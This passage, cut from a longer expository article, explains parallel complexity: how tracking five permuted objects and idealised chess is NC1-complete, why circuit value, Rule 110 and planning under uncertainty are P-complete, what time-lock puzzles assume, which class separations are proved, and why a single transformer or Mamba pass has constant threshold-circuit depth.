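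Tracking one of the five balls is enough. If the final cycle moves ball A, then A ends up away from its starting position exactly when the formula is true. A system that records only A's position has five states, and its updates still generate A5, although Liu, Ash and colleagues give the size of the smallest non-solvable system as 60 states, one for each element of A5.

### From five balls to a chessboard

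Merrill and colleagues use this one-ball question to show that chess is at least as hard to track. The five positions become the squares a8 to e8. A black rook on a8 stands for the ball they want to follow, and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8 stand for the other four. Each swap of two positions becomes a fixed sequence of moves, such as the twelve plies that exchange a8 and c8:

| Ply | Move | Piece from a8 | Piece from c8 | White's piece |
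|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a8a7 | a7 | c8 | a1 |
| 2 | a1b1 | a7 | c8 | b1 |
| 3 | c8c6 | a7 | c6 | b1 |
| 4 | b1a1 | a7 | c6 | a1 |
| 5 | a7c7 | c7 | c6 | a1 |
| 6 | a1b1 | c7 | c6 | b1 |
| 7 | c6a6 | c7 | a6 | b1 |
| 8 | b1a1 | c7 | a6 | a1 |
| 9 | c7c8 | c8 | a6 | a1 |
| 10 | a1b1 | c8 | a6 | b1 |
| 11 | a6a8 | c8 | a8 | b1 |
| 12 | b1a1 | c8 | a8 | a1 |

At the end, White's piece is back on a1 and it is Black's turn, so another swap can follow. All of Black's moves run straight along a rank or a file, which both a rook and a queen can do, so the same twelve moves are legal whichever of the five pieces stand on a8 and c8. The proof depends on this, because someone translating a list of swaps into chess can then look up the moves for each swap independently, without knowing where the rook is.

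Any permutation of five objects takes at most four swaps, so it can be encoded in at most 48 plies. After the whole list has been played, the rook is on a8 exactly when the ball it represents is back in its original position. A constant-depth method for tracking chess could therefore be used to track the five balls, and so to solve every problem in NC1, in constant depth. Since the tree method tracks chess in logarithmic depth, tracking chess is NC1-complete.

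Merrill and colleagues note that a standard game can reach this unusual starting position. Black would have to promote at least three pawns to have four queens. A fixed sequence of moves can therefore come before the swaps, so the result also applies to games that begin from the usual position. It concerns only where the pieces end up, not how hard it is to judge who is winning.

### Notation, draws and ordinary games

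The proof depends on source-target notation. The reduction fails in standard notation, where the first ply above would be Ra7 if a rook made the move and Qa7 if a queen did. The translator would have to know where the rook was to write the moves down, but finding the rook is the problem the moves were supposed to encode. A reader could also find the rook just by looking for Black's last move that begins with R.

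This doesn't prove that standard notation is easy to track, because it usually leaves out the starting square. After Nd2, a reader may have to work out which knight could have moved there. The theorem also holds for source-target notation, which experimenters use too. In *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), researchers prefer it because naming the starting square lets them ask a model about a particular piece. The models in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) are also trained on it.

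The same structure appears outside chess. Merrill and colleagues give the examples of a Python program that repeatedly swaps entries in a list, and a story in which five people trade coins, all but one of them dimes. A line such as "Alice and Carl trade coins" doesn't identify the coins. The wording matters here too. Merrill and colleagues note that an earlier test of entity tracking by Kim and Schuster used a format that isn't NC1-complete.

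Draws are a more serious problem for the chess version. Merrill and colleagues ignore them when defining the task, but under the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, a game ends automatically when the same position occurs for the fifth time. Swapping two queens leaves the board looking the same, so four swaps in a row can end the game. The game also ends when each player has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Those 150 plies allow only twelve complete swaps.

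Captures and pawn moves restart this count, but sixteen pawns can make at most six moves each and there can be at most 30 captures, so it can restart at most 126 times. No game can therefore last longer than 127 × 150, or 19,050 plies. This limit makes the number of possible games finite, and a lookup table for all of them, however large, would have constant depth. The classification therefore does not apply to chess under the full rules.

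The theorem is about an idealised game in which the pieces move as usual and play can go on forever. This is the right model for a program that only updates a board and doesn't have to detect draws. Walker and Lyons's benchmark, which doesn't track repetition, is close to this model. The results for balls, coins and list entries don't depend on the idealisation, because no rule limits how many times they can be swapped.

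The theorem also describes the worst case, but for the balls, typical lists are about as hard as the worst ones. Suppose we start with any list of permutations of five objects. Between each pair of neighbours, we insert a random permutation followed by one that undoes it, and we add one more random permutation at the end. We then merge each original entry with the inserted permutations next to it. The new list is completely random, but its combined effect differs from the original's only by the permutation added at the end, which we know and can undo. A method that was right for 99% of random lists would therefore be right 99% of the time on any list.

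People don't play chess like this, though. To find out what stands on a square, we can trace the piece back through its own moves, as with the bishop that went from f1 to d3 to c4. This chain is as long as the number of moves the piece has made, which is usually far smaller than the number of plies in the game. In the nine-ply opening, no piece moved more than twice. If no piece has moved more than 16 times, four rounds of doubling can trace every piece to its starting square, while merging 80 plies takes seven rounds. In the swapping game, the rook makes three moves in every swap it takes part in, so its chain can grow with the game. Walker and Lyons test models on games of random legal moves as well as human games, because a model can do well on human games by relying on familiar openings and likely arrangements of pieces.

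## Problems that resist any number of processors, and what is proved about them

Following a chess game on a fixed board takes a depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of plies. For many other problems that one processor solves quickly, nobody has found a parallel method whose depth stays below some fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. The standard example is the spreadsheet of yes-or-no cells. Theorists usually replace the cells with logic gates and call the task the circuit value problem. The task is to find a circuit's output bit, given its input bits and a list of its gates and wires.

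One processor can work through the gates in order. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) notes that the problem remains P-complete even when the list already places each gate after the ones it depends on, so the difficulty isn't in finding that order.

Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that circuit value is P-complete by showing how to turn any polynomial-time program into a circuit. If a program runs for 1,000 steps on a simple machine that reads and writes one cell of a memory tape at a time, its run can be laid out as a grid with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. The contents of a cell after a step depend only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step, so one small group of gates can compute them, and the same group works everywhere in the grid. About a million copies, wired together, reproduce the whole run. Because the copies are identical, many processors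 can write down the circuit at once. A fast parallel method for circuit value would therefore give one for every polynomial-time program.

Restricting the gates doesn't make the problem much easier to parallelize. Liu and colleagues point out that many variants remain P-complete. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) uses one with no "not" gates, in which each internal gate has exactly two input wires and two output wires. We can do without "not" by carrying every bit on a pair of wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite. Swapping the two wires then negates the bit.

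### Why the tree of merged updates breaks down

We can treat a circuit as a list of updates to a memory that holds one bit per gate. Each update computes one gate and stores the result. These updates are functions, so we can still group them however we like, but the merged function becomes hard to describe.

If each gate reads only the two gates before it, the first half of the circuit passes only two bits to the second. A four-row table can then describe a block of any length, and the tree method works in logarithmic depth. If 100 wires cross from one half to the other, the table needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. A list of the gates in both halves is much shorter, but applying it takes as many dependent steps as the original circuit.

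The merged lists for chess stay short because the contents of each square come entirely from one earlier square. In a circuit, each gate combines two earlier bits, each of those may combine two more, and later gates reuse the same intermediate results, so a merged description can grow long. P-completeness is good evidence that no clever description avoids this growth, but it isn't a proof.

### Rule 110

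The updates don't have to be complicated. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed local rule. Each cell holds 0 or 1. In the next row a cell is 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour was 1, except that it becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours were 1. Starting from a single 1, the first six rows are:

```
0 0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 1 1 0 1
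0 1 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 0 1
```

All the cells in a row can change at the same time, so the depth of this procedure is the number of rows. Predicting one cell in a distant row is P-complete. Liu and colleagues argue that this prediction is serial because Rule 110 is Turing-complete, meaning that a suitable starting row can make it carry out any computation. Turing-completeness alone isn't quite enough, because the simulation might be extremely slow, and Matthew Cook's original proof did need exponentially many rows. The P-completeness result rests on a construction that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found in 2006, which needs only polynomially many.

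Shortcuts for computing a cell do exist, so Liu and colleagues also go too far when they write that it requires simulating every step. A cell's value depends on only 21 cells ten rows earlier, so a table with 2²¹ entries, about two million, lets us jump ten rows at a time and cover 1,000 rows in 100 look-ups. Jumping 20 rows at a time takes a table with about two trillion entries. If NC and P are different, no polynomial amount of hardware reduces the depth to a power of the logarithm, but smaller savings remain possible.

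### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning under uncertainty. At each step an agent chooses an action, moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action, and collects a reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy is P-complete. They also proved that the problem is in NC if every action has only one possible outcome in each state.

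A delivery van that serves 100 towns shows where the difference comes from. If the van always reaches the town it is sent to, a 100-by-100 table can record the best reward for getting from each town to every other town in one leg. Combining the table with itself gives the best total rewards for two legs, repeating the step gives them for four, and six rounds are enough for 64. Each round compares 100 possible midpoints for each pair of towns and keeps only the best route.

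Suppose instead that bad weather sometimes sends the van to the wrong town. A plan can then lead to any of several towns, and the best plan depends on how much each town is worth later on, so a merged block can't discard plans until those values are known. With two actions in each town, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules for a single leg and 2²⁰⁰ for two.

A short construction turns circuits without "not" gates into planning problems. At an "or" gate the agent chooses which of the two incoming wires to follow back, and at an "and" gate a coin toss decides. The agent wins by reaching an input bit that is 1. It can guarantee a win exactly when the circuit's output is 1, because a choice needs only one good branch while a coin toss needs both branches to be good. Deciding whether the best policy wins with certainty therefore solves the circuit value problem.

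The Papadimitriou–Tsitsiklis result is about finding a policy, and Liu and colleagues prove a companion result about carrying one out. They show that in certain decision processes, carrying out even an approximately optimal policy is inherently serial. For example, if each state contains a circuit and the agent earns its reward by naming the circuit's output, choosing a good action means evaluating the circuit. They add that exponentially many processors could avoid this serial work by guessing whole sequences of states at random and checking every step of a guess at once. The expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

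The experimental evidence is mixed. Programs that play the board game Hex do better when they examine more positions during the game, but this increases the total computation as well as the sequential depth. A comparison from robot control is more informative. In a simulated humanoid task, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider network does far more computation. However, the deeper network may simply be easier to train.

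### Rebuilding a chess position and judging it

Judging a chess position is a separate problem from rebuilding it from the game's moves. An ordinary chessboard has finitely many positions, so complexity theory can describe how the difficulty of judging them grows only if the board grows too.

The position can still be rebuilt in parallel on an *n*-by-*n* board. Tracing a square's contents back through the moves, as with the bishop on c4, only requires remembering the current square and the place in the list. Tracking plain moves is therefore in L, and its depth grows at most as the square of the logarithm of the input size. For a million plies on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, Ladner and Fischer's formula gives about 21 × 20, or 420 levels of gates.

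The extra logarithm is probably unavoidable for swaps. Stephen Cook and Pierre McKenzie proved in 1987 that composing permutations is L-complete when the number of objects grows with the list. With five objects, the problem is only NC1-complete.

Judging the position is far harder. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that determining who wins an *n*-by-*n* chess position under perfect play takes exponential time. Unlike most results about hard problems, this one doesn't depend on a conjecture. No polynomial number of processors can solve such positions in polynomial time, because the total work is too great. Judging generalised chess therefore lies outside P, and the term "inherently serial" doesn't apply to it. Liu and colleagues make the same reservation about their own hypothesis, noting that beyond P the amount of computation matters more than its depth.

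The exponential bound relies on games that can last exponentially many moves. James Storer showed in 1983 that limiting games to a polynomial number of moves makes the problem PSPACE-complete, one of the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Exponentially many processors could then examine every line of play at once, with a depth roughly equal to the length of the game.

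Chess search involves a smaller version of this choice between work and depth. With 30 legal moves in each position, a ten-ply search reaches about 6 × 10¹⁴ final positions. With enough processors, a program could assess them all at once, then combine the results in ten rounds, each picking the best move for the side to play. Alpha-beta pruning, the usual way to save work, skips moves that earlier results show can't matter. With ideal move ordering it examines only about 49 million final positions, but it has to wait for those earlier results before it can skip anything.

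### Puzzles that depend on a long chain

Cryptographers have built practical systems on the belief that some chains of computation can't be shortened. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles in 1996. The maker of a puzzle multiplies two secret primes *p* and *q* to get *N*, publishes *N* and a starting number *x*, and uses the result of squaring *x* *t* times modulo *N* to hide a message. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do all *t* squarings one after another.

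Squaring *t* times raises *x* to the power 2^*t*, but the maker, who knows the primes *p* and *q*, can replace that exponent with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For example, with the primes 7 and 11, a starting number of 2 and ten squarings, the exponent is 1,024. Its remainder on division by 60 is 4, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. Squaring ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally the same answer, 16.

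In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle called LCS35 to mark the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Solving it takes 79,685,186,856,218 squarings modulo a 2,048-bit number, but Rivest needed only about 2,100 to make it. He chose the count so that solving it would take about 35 years, allowing for faster chips. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, finished in April 2019 after about three and a half years on one core of an ordinary desktop processor. By then, a group called Cryptophage was close to finishing after about two months on specialised hardware.

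Neither Fabrot nor Cryptophage shortened the chain of squarings. Fabrot's processor did about 720,000 squarings a second. Cryptophage went faster by running the many small multiplications inside each squaring in parallel. A chain of fixed length therefore guarantees a delay only if its designer can predict how long one squaring will take on the best future hardware.

Nobody has proved that repeated squaring is inherently serial, and it isn't known to be P-complete. Lior Rotem and Gil Segev showed in 2020 that any method that speeds it up using only additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions modulo *N* could also be used to factor *N*, but their proof doesn't cover methods that use the bits of the numbers in other ways. A fast factoring algorithm would make every puzzle of this type quick to solve. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* on 25 November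 that AI companies almost certainly had unpublished results on deployed cryptography, though he didn't know which systems they affected.

MinRoot, a newer design proposed in 2022 for the Ethereum blockchain, has already turned out to provide less delay than expected. It is a candidate verifiable delay function, meaning that it should take a long time to compute with any number of processors, while its answer is quick to check. It repeatedly takes fifth roots modulo a prime of about 256 bits. Checking a root takes three multiplications, and its designers assumed that finding one takes about 250 in sequence.

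In 2024 Alex Biryukov, Ben Fisch and colleagues, including one of MinRoot's designers, showed how parallel computing can shorten the calculation of each fifth root. Their attack uses the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. Many processors multiply the number by different fifth powers whose roots are known, until one gets a result that factors into small primes. The processors then look up the roots of those primes in a table prepared in advance and multiply them together in a tree. The attack needs an enormous number of processors, but it contradicts the assumption behind the design. The roots are still computed one after another, but each takes less time.

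### What is proved and what is assumed

The claims about chess and planning depend on separations between complexity classes, only some of which have been proved. The table gives their status on 5 December 2026. AC0 is TC0 without threshold gates, so its circuits use only "and", "or" and "not" gates. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

| Separation | Status | What it implies |
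|---|---|---|
| AC0 ≠ TC0 | Proved in the 1980s | Without gates that can count, constant depth isn't enough to track a light switch |
| TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open | Constant depth isn't enough to track five balls or idealised chess |
| NC1 ≠ L | Open | Logarithmic depth isn't enough to track a growing number of balls |
| NC ≠ P | Open | Rule 110 and planning under uncertainty are inherently serial |
| P ≠ EXPTIME | Proved in the 1960s | Perfect play in generalised chess takes more than polynomial time |

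*Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a quantitative version of the first row: a circuit of this kind with depth *d* needs at least exp(Ω(*n*^(1/(*d*−1)))) gates and wires to compute the parity of *n* bits. Ω stands for a constant factor that may depend on *d*. The exponent can't be improved, because a simple construction matches it. For 100 bits, a circuit with two levels of gates needs one "and" gate for each of the 2⁹⁹ patterns with an odd number of 1s. Splitting the bits into ten groups of ten reduces this to 512 patterns for each group and 512 more to combine the groups.

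The proof fixes most of the input bits at random. This usually makes the bottom levels of the circuit so simple that they can be merged with the level above, and repeating the step removes one level after another. Parity doesn't simplify this way, because the parity of the remaining bits still depends on every one of them. The method fails against TC0 because a threshold gate with half its inputs fixed still compares a count of the others with a threshold.

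Another unconditional result concerns rounds of communication. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a book of *n* pages, and each page names a page in the other's book. They want to know where they end up after following *k* references from Alice's first page. If they take turns, *k* short messages are enough. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson proved in 1993 that with one round fewer, they must exchange on the order of *n*/*k*² bits, as long as *k* is not too large. With a million pages and ten references, that is roughly 10,000 bits instead of 200.

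Tracing a chess piece back through its moves follows the same type of chain. The bound holds no matter how much Alice and Bob compute between messages, so it limits the flow of information and not circuit depth. It nevertheless yields unconditional lower bounds for transformers.

Ran Raz and Pierre McKenzie proved in the 1990s that some problems can be solved by polynomial-size circuits without "not" gates, but only if the depth of those circuits grows faster than any fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. This is the analogue of NC ≠ P for circuits without "not" gates. The result doesn't carry over to ordinary circuits, because "not" gates can make a circuit much smaller even when the same output could be computed without them.

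### How close the proofs come to TC0 ≠ NC1

The open-problems page *TC0 wires*, last verified on 10 August 2026, lists this separation as open. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký showed that a lower bound only slightly above linear would be enough to prove it, without directly ruling out every polynomial size. The bound would have to show that, for some fixed ε above zero, evaluating logical formulas takes *n*^(1+ε) wires in threshold circuits of every constant depth.

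The reason is that large formulas break up into small ones. Suppose constant-depth threshold circuits could evaluate a formula of *n* symbols with *n*³ wires. We can then cut a balanced formula into about *n*^(1−δ) pieces of *n*^δ symbols each. Each piece needs *n*^(3δ) wires, so the total is about *n*^(1+2δ). The pieces are stacked about 1/δ high, so the depth stays constant. A small enough δ brings the number of wires as close to *n* as we like. A lower bound only slightly above *n* would therefore contradict the assumption, and the same argument works for any other polynomial in place of *n*³.

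The best known bound of this type is for parity, which needs about *n*^(1 + *c*^(−*d*)) wires at depth *d*, with *c* ≈ 2.41. The excess over *n* shrinks quickly as depth increases. Ignoring constants, a depth-3 circuit with a million inputs needs about 2.7 times as many wires as inputs, while a depth-10 circuit needs only 1.002 times as many. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem would separate TC0 from NC1 if it held for every *c* above 1. Parity can't be used for this because it is in TC0.

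Lower bounds for very shallow circuits are much stronger. In August, Nag (2026) proved in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* that some problem requires nearly *n*³ wires in threshold circuits of depth two. But the problem comes from a class far larger than NC1, and the proof doesn't extend to every constant depth.

Such proofs are also hard to find for a general reason. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich observed in the 1990s that most lower-bound proofs identify a property that no function with small circuits has. The property is usually easy to check from a function's full table of values, and most random functions have it. They called such arguments natural proofs. Checking for such a property also distinguishes random functions from those with small circuits.

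Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to pass every efficient test of this kind. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold built candidates in TC0. If those functions are secure enough, no natural proof can show that a problem needs constant-depth threshold circuits of more than polynomial size. An attack that broke every such candidate would remove this barrier.

Some arguments avoid the barrier. Diagonalisation, for example, constructs a problem that every small circuit gets wrong on at least one input, and it doesn't rely on a property that most functions share. Ryan Williams used a related method in 2010 to prove limits on AC0 circuits with extra gates that count modulo a fixed number. This method requires an algorithm that analyses circuits slightly faster than brute force. For threshold circuits of every constant depth, such algorithms are known only when the circuits have barely more wires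 than inputs.

### What the results of autumn 2026 settle about depth

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's results as of 7 October, lists 40 groups of papers on theoretical computer science. Judging by the titles, none separates TC0 from NC1 or NC from P. One result, L = RL = BPL, shows that random bits don't let a machine with logarithmic memory solve more problems. It doesn't change the known depth, because those problems already had circuits whose depth grows as the square of the logarithm of the input size. Another result is a lower bound for AC0-type circuits of depth three that improves on the square-root exponent from parity, but it is still far from covering every constant depth.

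The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of handling bits. VP contains the polynomials of moderate degree that such circuits compute with polynomially many gates. VNP also allows sums of exponentially many terms. Its hardest example is the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid of numbers. If every entry is 0 or 1, the permanent counts the ways to place *n* rooks on squares marked 1 so that no two share a row or column. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound on circuit size of 2^(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))), which is *n* raised to a power that grows as the cube root of log *n*. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's separate proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

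Any circuit in VP can be rebuilt with depth proportional to (log *n*)² and only polynomially many gates, so arithmetic of moderate degree is never inherently serial. The theorem does not cover repeated squaring, because its degree doubles at every step. It does weaken an argument by Liu and colleagues, who infer that grade-school word problems are inherently serial because they resemble the circuit value problem with arithmetic in place of logic. This arithmetic version is P-complete in general, but word problems that mostly add quantities and rarely multiply one result by another can be parallelised.

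For ordinary circuits, the counterpart of VP ≠ VNP would be that circuits of polynomial size and depth (log *n*)² can't compute counting problems such as the permanent. Computational Complexity stresses that VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply this, because circuits limited to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than circuits that work on bits. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that NC ≠ P, because nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the permanent, and separating NC from P requires a polynomial-time problem that isn't in NC.

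A second November result, a bound on circuit size, does apply to ordinary circuits, though OpenAI apparently overlooked it. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found in that proof a bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Until then, the best bound on general circuits for any explicit problem was about 3.1*n* gates, according to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026).

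OpenAI's computer-checked proof covered a special type of network. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplied a checked translation to circuits of two-input gates. For an input of *n* bits in total, such circuits need on the order of *n*(log *n*)^η gates, where η is a positive number the proof doesn't specify.

This is a bound on work. Element distinctness needs very little depth, because a circuit can compare all pairs of items at the same time. For 1,024 items that takes 523,776 comparisons, but a few levels of gates are enough for a list of any length. Because the problem is in TC0, no bound on it can separate TC0 from a larger class. The result does provide something theorists had looked for since the 1970s, an explicit problem that circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve with a number of gates proportional to *n*. No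 circuits of that size solve element distinctness at any depth.

The same autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve logical puzzles of a certain form. The refutation is a reason to hold other unproved conjectures less firmly. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of it, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow wrote on 24 November that settling P versus NP was still far out of reach for both people and machines. A day later, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof wouldn't by itself settle whether chess tracking needs growing depth or whether Rule 110 is inherently serial, since both questions are about problems inside P.

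## Why one pass through a transformer has a fixed depth

Suppose a transformer reads the nine-ply opening with one token for each move. In the first layer, the d3c4 token can attend to all eight earlier moves, but only to the moves themselves, because no earlier layer has computed anything about them. It can find f1d3, the latest ply that ended on d3. In the same layer, the f1d3 token can check that no earlier ply touched f1. In the second layer, the d3c4 token reads that result, which is enough to identify the capturing piece as the bishop.

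Pieces that have moved more often take a few more layers to trace. After the first layer, every move can carry a pointer to the same piece's previous move. The second layer can follow that pointer and read the one stored there, which leads back two of the piece's moves. Each further layer can double the distance, so the third can go back four moves and the tenth 512.

Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 5 can't use anything layer 20 computes, even at an earlier position in the list. A longer game therefore makes the computation wider but adds no layers.

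The depth of a single layer is less obvious because attention sums contributions from every position it has access to. Adding *n* numbers takes logarithmic depth with two-input gates but only constant depth with threshold gates, which can take any number of inputs. The fixed depth of a pass is therefore the depth of a threshold circuit.

### Turning a layer into gates

Let *h*ᵢ be the list of numbers, or vector, at position *i*. An attention head compares it with each vector *h*ⱼ in view to get a score *s*(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ). The head's output is a weighted average,

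*a*ᵢ = Σⱼ *s*(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) *h*ⱼ / *Z*ᵢ, where *Z*ᵢ = Σⱼ *s*(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ).

The rest of the layer combines the outputs of all the heads with *h*ᵢ. This part includes a small feed-forward network and normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard average and spread.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, convert this computation into a circuit by assuming that each vector takes only *c* log₂ *n* bits, for some fixed *c*. This allows only *n*^*c* possible vectors, so a lookup table for any function of one vector has polynomial size. The tables for whole games were too large because they needed an entry for every move list, but these need entries only for the possible values of one or two vectors. With 1,024 tokens and 20 bits per vector, a table for one vector has about a million rows. A circuit for this table has three levels: "not" gates,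 then an "and" gate for each row, then an "or" gate for each output bit.

| Step | Method | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Turn each move and its place in the list into a vector (once) | Table | 3 |
| Score every pair of positions | Table | 3 |
| Add the scores to get *Z*ᵢ | Threshold gates | *d*⊕ |
| Multiply each vector by its share of the total score | Table | 3 |
| Add the weighted vectors | Threshold gates | *d*⊕ |
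| Combine the heads, normalise and apply the feed-forward network | Table | 3 |

A transformer with *d* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*d*⊕)*d*, where *d*⊕ is the depth of a threshold circuit that adds *n* numbers. The length of the input doesn't appear in that formula.

To see why *d*⊕ is constant, suppose we have to add 1,024 whole numbers. We cut each number into blocks of ten bits. A block's value is below 1,024, so the 1,024 values in one block position add up to less than 2²⁰, and their total fits into twenty bits, the width of two blocks. Threshold gates can compute this total in the same way as the hours on the clock. The totals of the odd-numbered blocks fit side by side and form one long number, and the totals of the even-numbered blocks form another. We then only have to add these two numbers. A carry reaches a column exactly when some column to its right produces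 one and every column in between passes it on, and "and" and "or" gates can check this for all columns at once.

Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. Merrill and Sabharwal define addition so that it drops terms too small to change the sum, as ordinary hardware does.

### Precision and uniformity

The proof depends on limiting the number of bits in each vector. A vector of *c* log₂ *n* bits can store a move's index in the list, which takes 14 bits for 10,000 moves, but not the whole list. If one vector could hold the whole game, the final step of a layer could in principle map it directly to the answer. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, early proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed infinite precision.

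Lookup tables describe real networks poorly, however. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes 65,536 bits, so a table for it would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rows. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, avoids the tables by showing that constant-depth threshold circuits can do the arithmetic directly. Such circuits can multiply or divide two numbers, and can even multiply *n* numbers together, a result William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington published in 2002. Standard attention also needs exponentials for its scores, and normalisation needs a square root. A circuit can approximate both by computing powers of a number in parallel and then adding them. The number of powers needed grows only in proportion to the number of bits wanted.

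With this method the limit holds even if the precision grows as a power of the input length. Chiang also proves it for exact arithmetic, provided the network has rational weights, no normalisation, and an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Chiang grants that these precisions are far beyond anything practical, but the results show that extra digits don't remove the limit.

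Actual hardware keeps only 16 or 32 bits of precision however long the input is, which makes a network weaker still. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) shows that a transformer with fixed precision can't check, at every length, whether a string consists of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s, even though that task is in TC0.

The other assumption is uniformity, the requirement that a machine with very little memory can construct the circuit for each input length. Transformers meet it easily because they repeat the same few circuits at every position, so the machine only has to keep track of the layer, the position and the length. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) describes how researchers later tightened the condition, so that a machine must answer any question about a circuit's wiring in time proportional to log *n*.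 Each tightening puts transformers into a smaller class, so a weaker conjecture is enough to conclude that they can't do something.

### What follows for five balls and for chess

If TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer with fixed weights fails, at some lengths, to find the combined effect of a list of permutations of five objects. This problem is NC1-complete, and a transformer that solved it at every length would do so with constant-depth circuits, which would make the two classes equal. The same is true of idealised chess in source-target notation.

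The errors also can't be confined to a few contrived lists. Any list of permutations can be disguised as a random one, so a transformer that was right on 99% of random lists at every length would yield constant-depth circuits that are right on all lists. Those circuits might not be easy to construct, so ruling them out takes a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that covers such circuits too.

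A fixed transformer can track four balls over a sequence of any length, but none can track five unless TC0 = NC1. Chiang observes that every yes-or-no question about a system with finitely many states is either NC1-complete or answerable by constant-depth circuits with gates that count modulo a fixed number. Tracking four balls is a question of the second, easier type, and earlier work had shown that transformers with the idealised form of attention and suitable position markers can answer all questions of that type.

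These results apply to a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal exclude models that read back their own earlier output, and Liu and colleagues distinguish an architecture in TC0 from a model that runs that architecture many times in sequence.

### State-space models

State-space models are an alternative to transformers that process long inputs more cheaply. Each layer keeps a running vector and updates it with every new input *x*ᵢ:

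*h*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ *h*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ *x*ᵢ.

*A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are matrices, or grids of numbers. Merrill and colleagues prove that the two best-known models of this kind, Mamba and S4, have the same limit on tracking state as transformers, even though the formula looks like replaying a game one ply at a time. The model S4 is unrelated to the group of permutations of four objects.

If we substitute the formula into itself repeatedly, starting from an empty vector, we get

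*h*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*A*ᵢ *A*ᵢ₋₁ … *A*ⱼ₊₁) *B*ⱼ *x*ⱼ,

where *j* runs from 1 to *i*. No term in this sum depends on another. A circuit can work out all of them at once and add them, so the layer has constant depth as long as the products of matrices do.

In S4, every step uses the same matrix *A*, so each product is a power of *A*. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute powers of a fixed-size matrix. In Mamba, the matrix changes with the input but is always diagonal, so each number in the running vector has its own multiplier and never mixes with the others. The product then splits into separate products of ordinary numbers, which constant-depth threshold circuits can also compute.

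Diagonal updates are a bad fit for swaps because a swap moves numbers between entries, while a diagonal matrix can only rescale each number where it is. Diagonal updates also give the same result in any order, but the order of swaps matters. Merrill and colleagues show that changing coordinates doesn't help if the same change makes all the matrices diagonal. Stacking layers, with other operations between them, can do more than one layer can, but each layer adds only a constant amount of depth.

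The proof makes the usual assumption about precision and also assumes that the sum gives the same result as the recurrence, though rounding can make the two differ. It doesn't extend to arbitrary matrices. Recurrent layers with richer updates, such as those in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), can track states that Mamba can't. The proof also doesn't cover traditional recurrent networks, because they apply a nonlinear function at every step, which prevents the recurrence from unrolling into a sum.

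### A limit that needs no conjecture

The argument about five balls depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are not equal. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a different kind of limit that doesn't depend on any conjecture.

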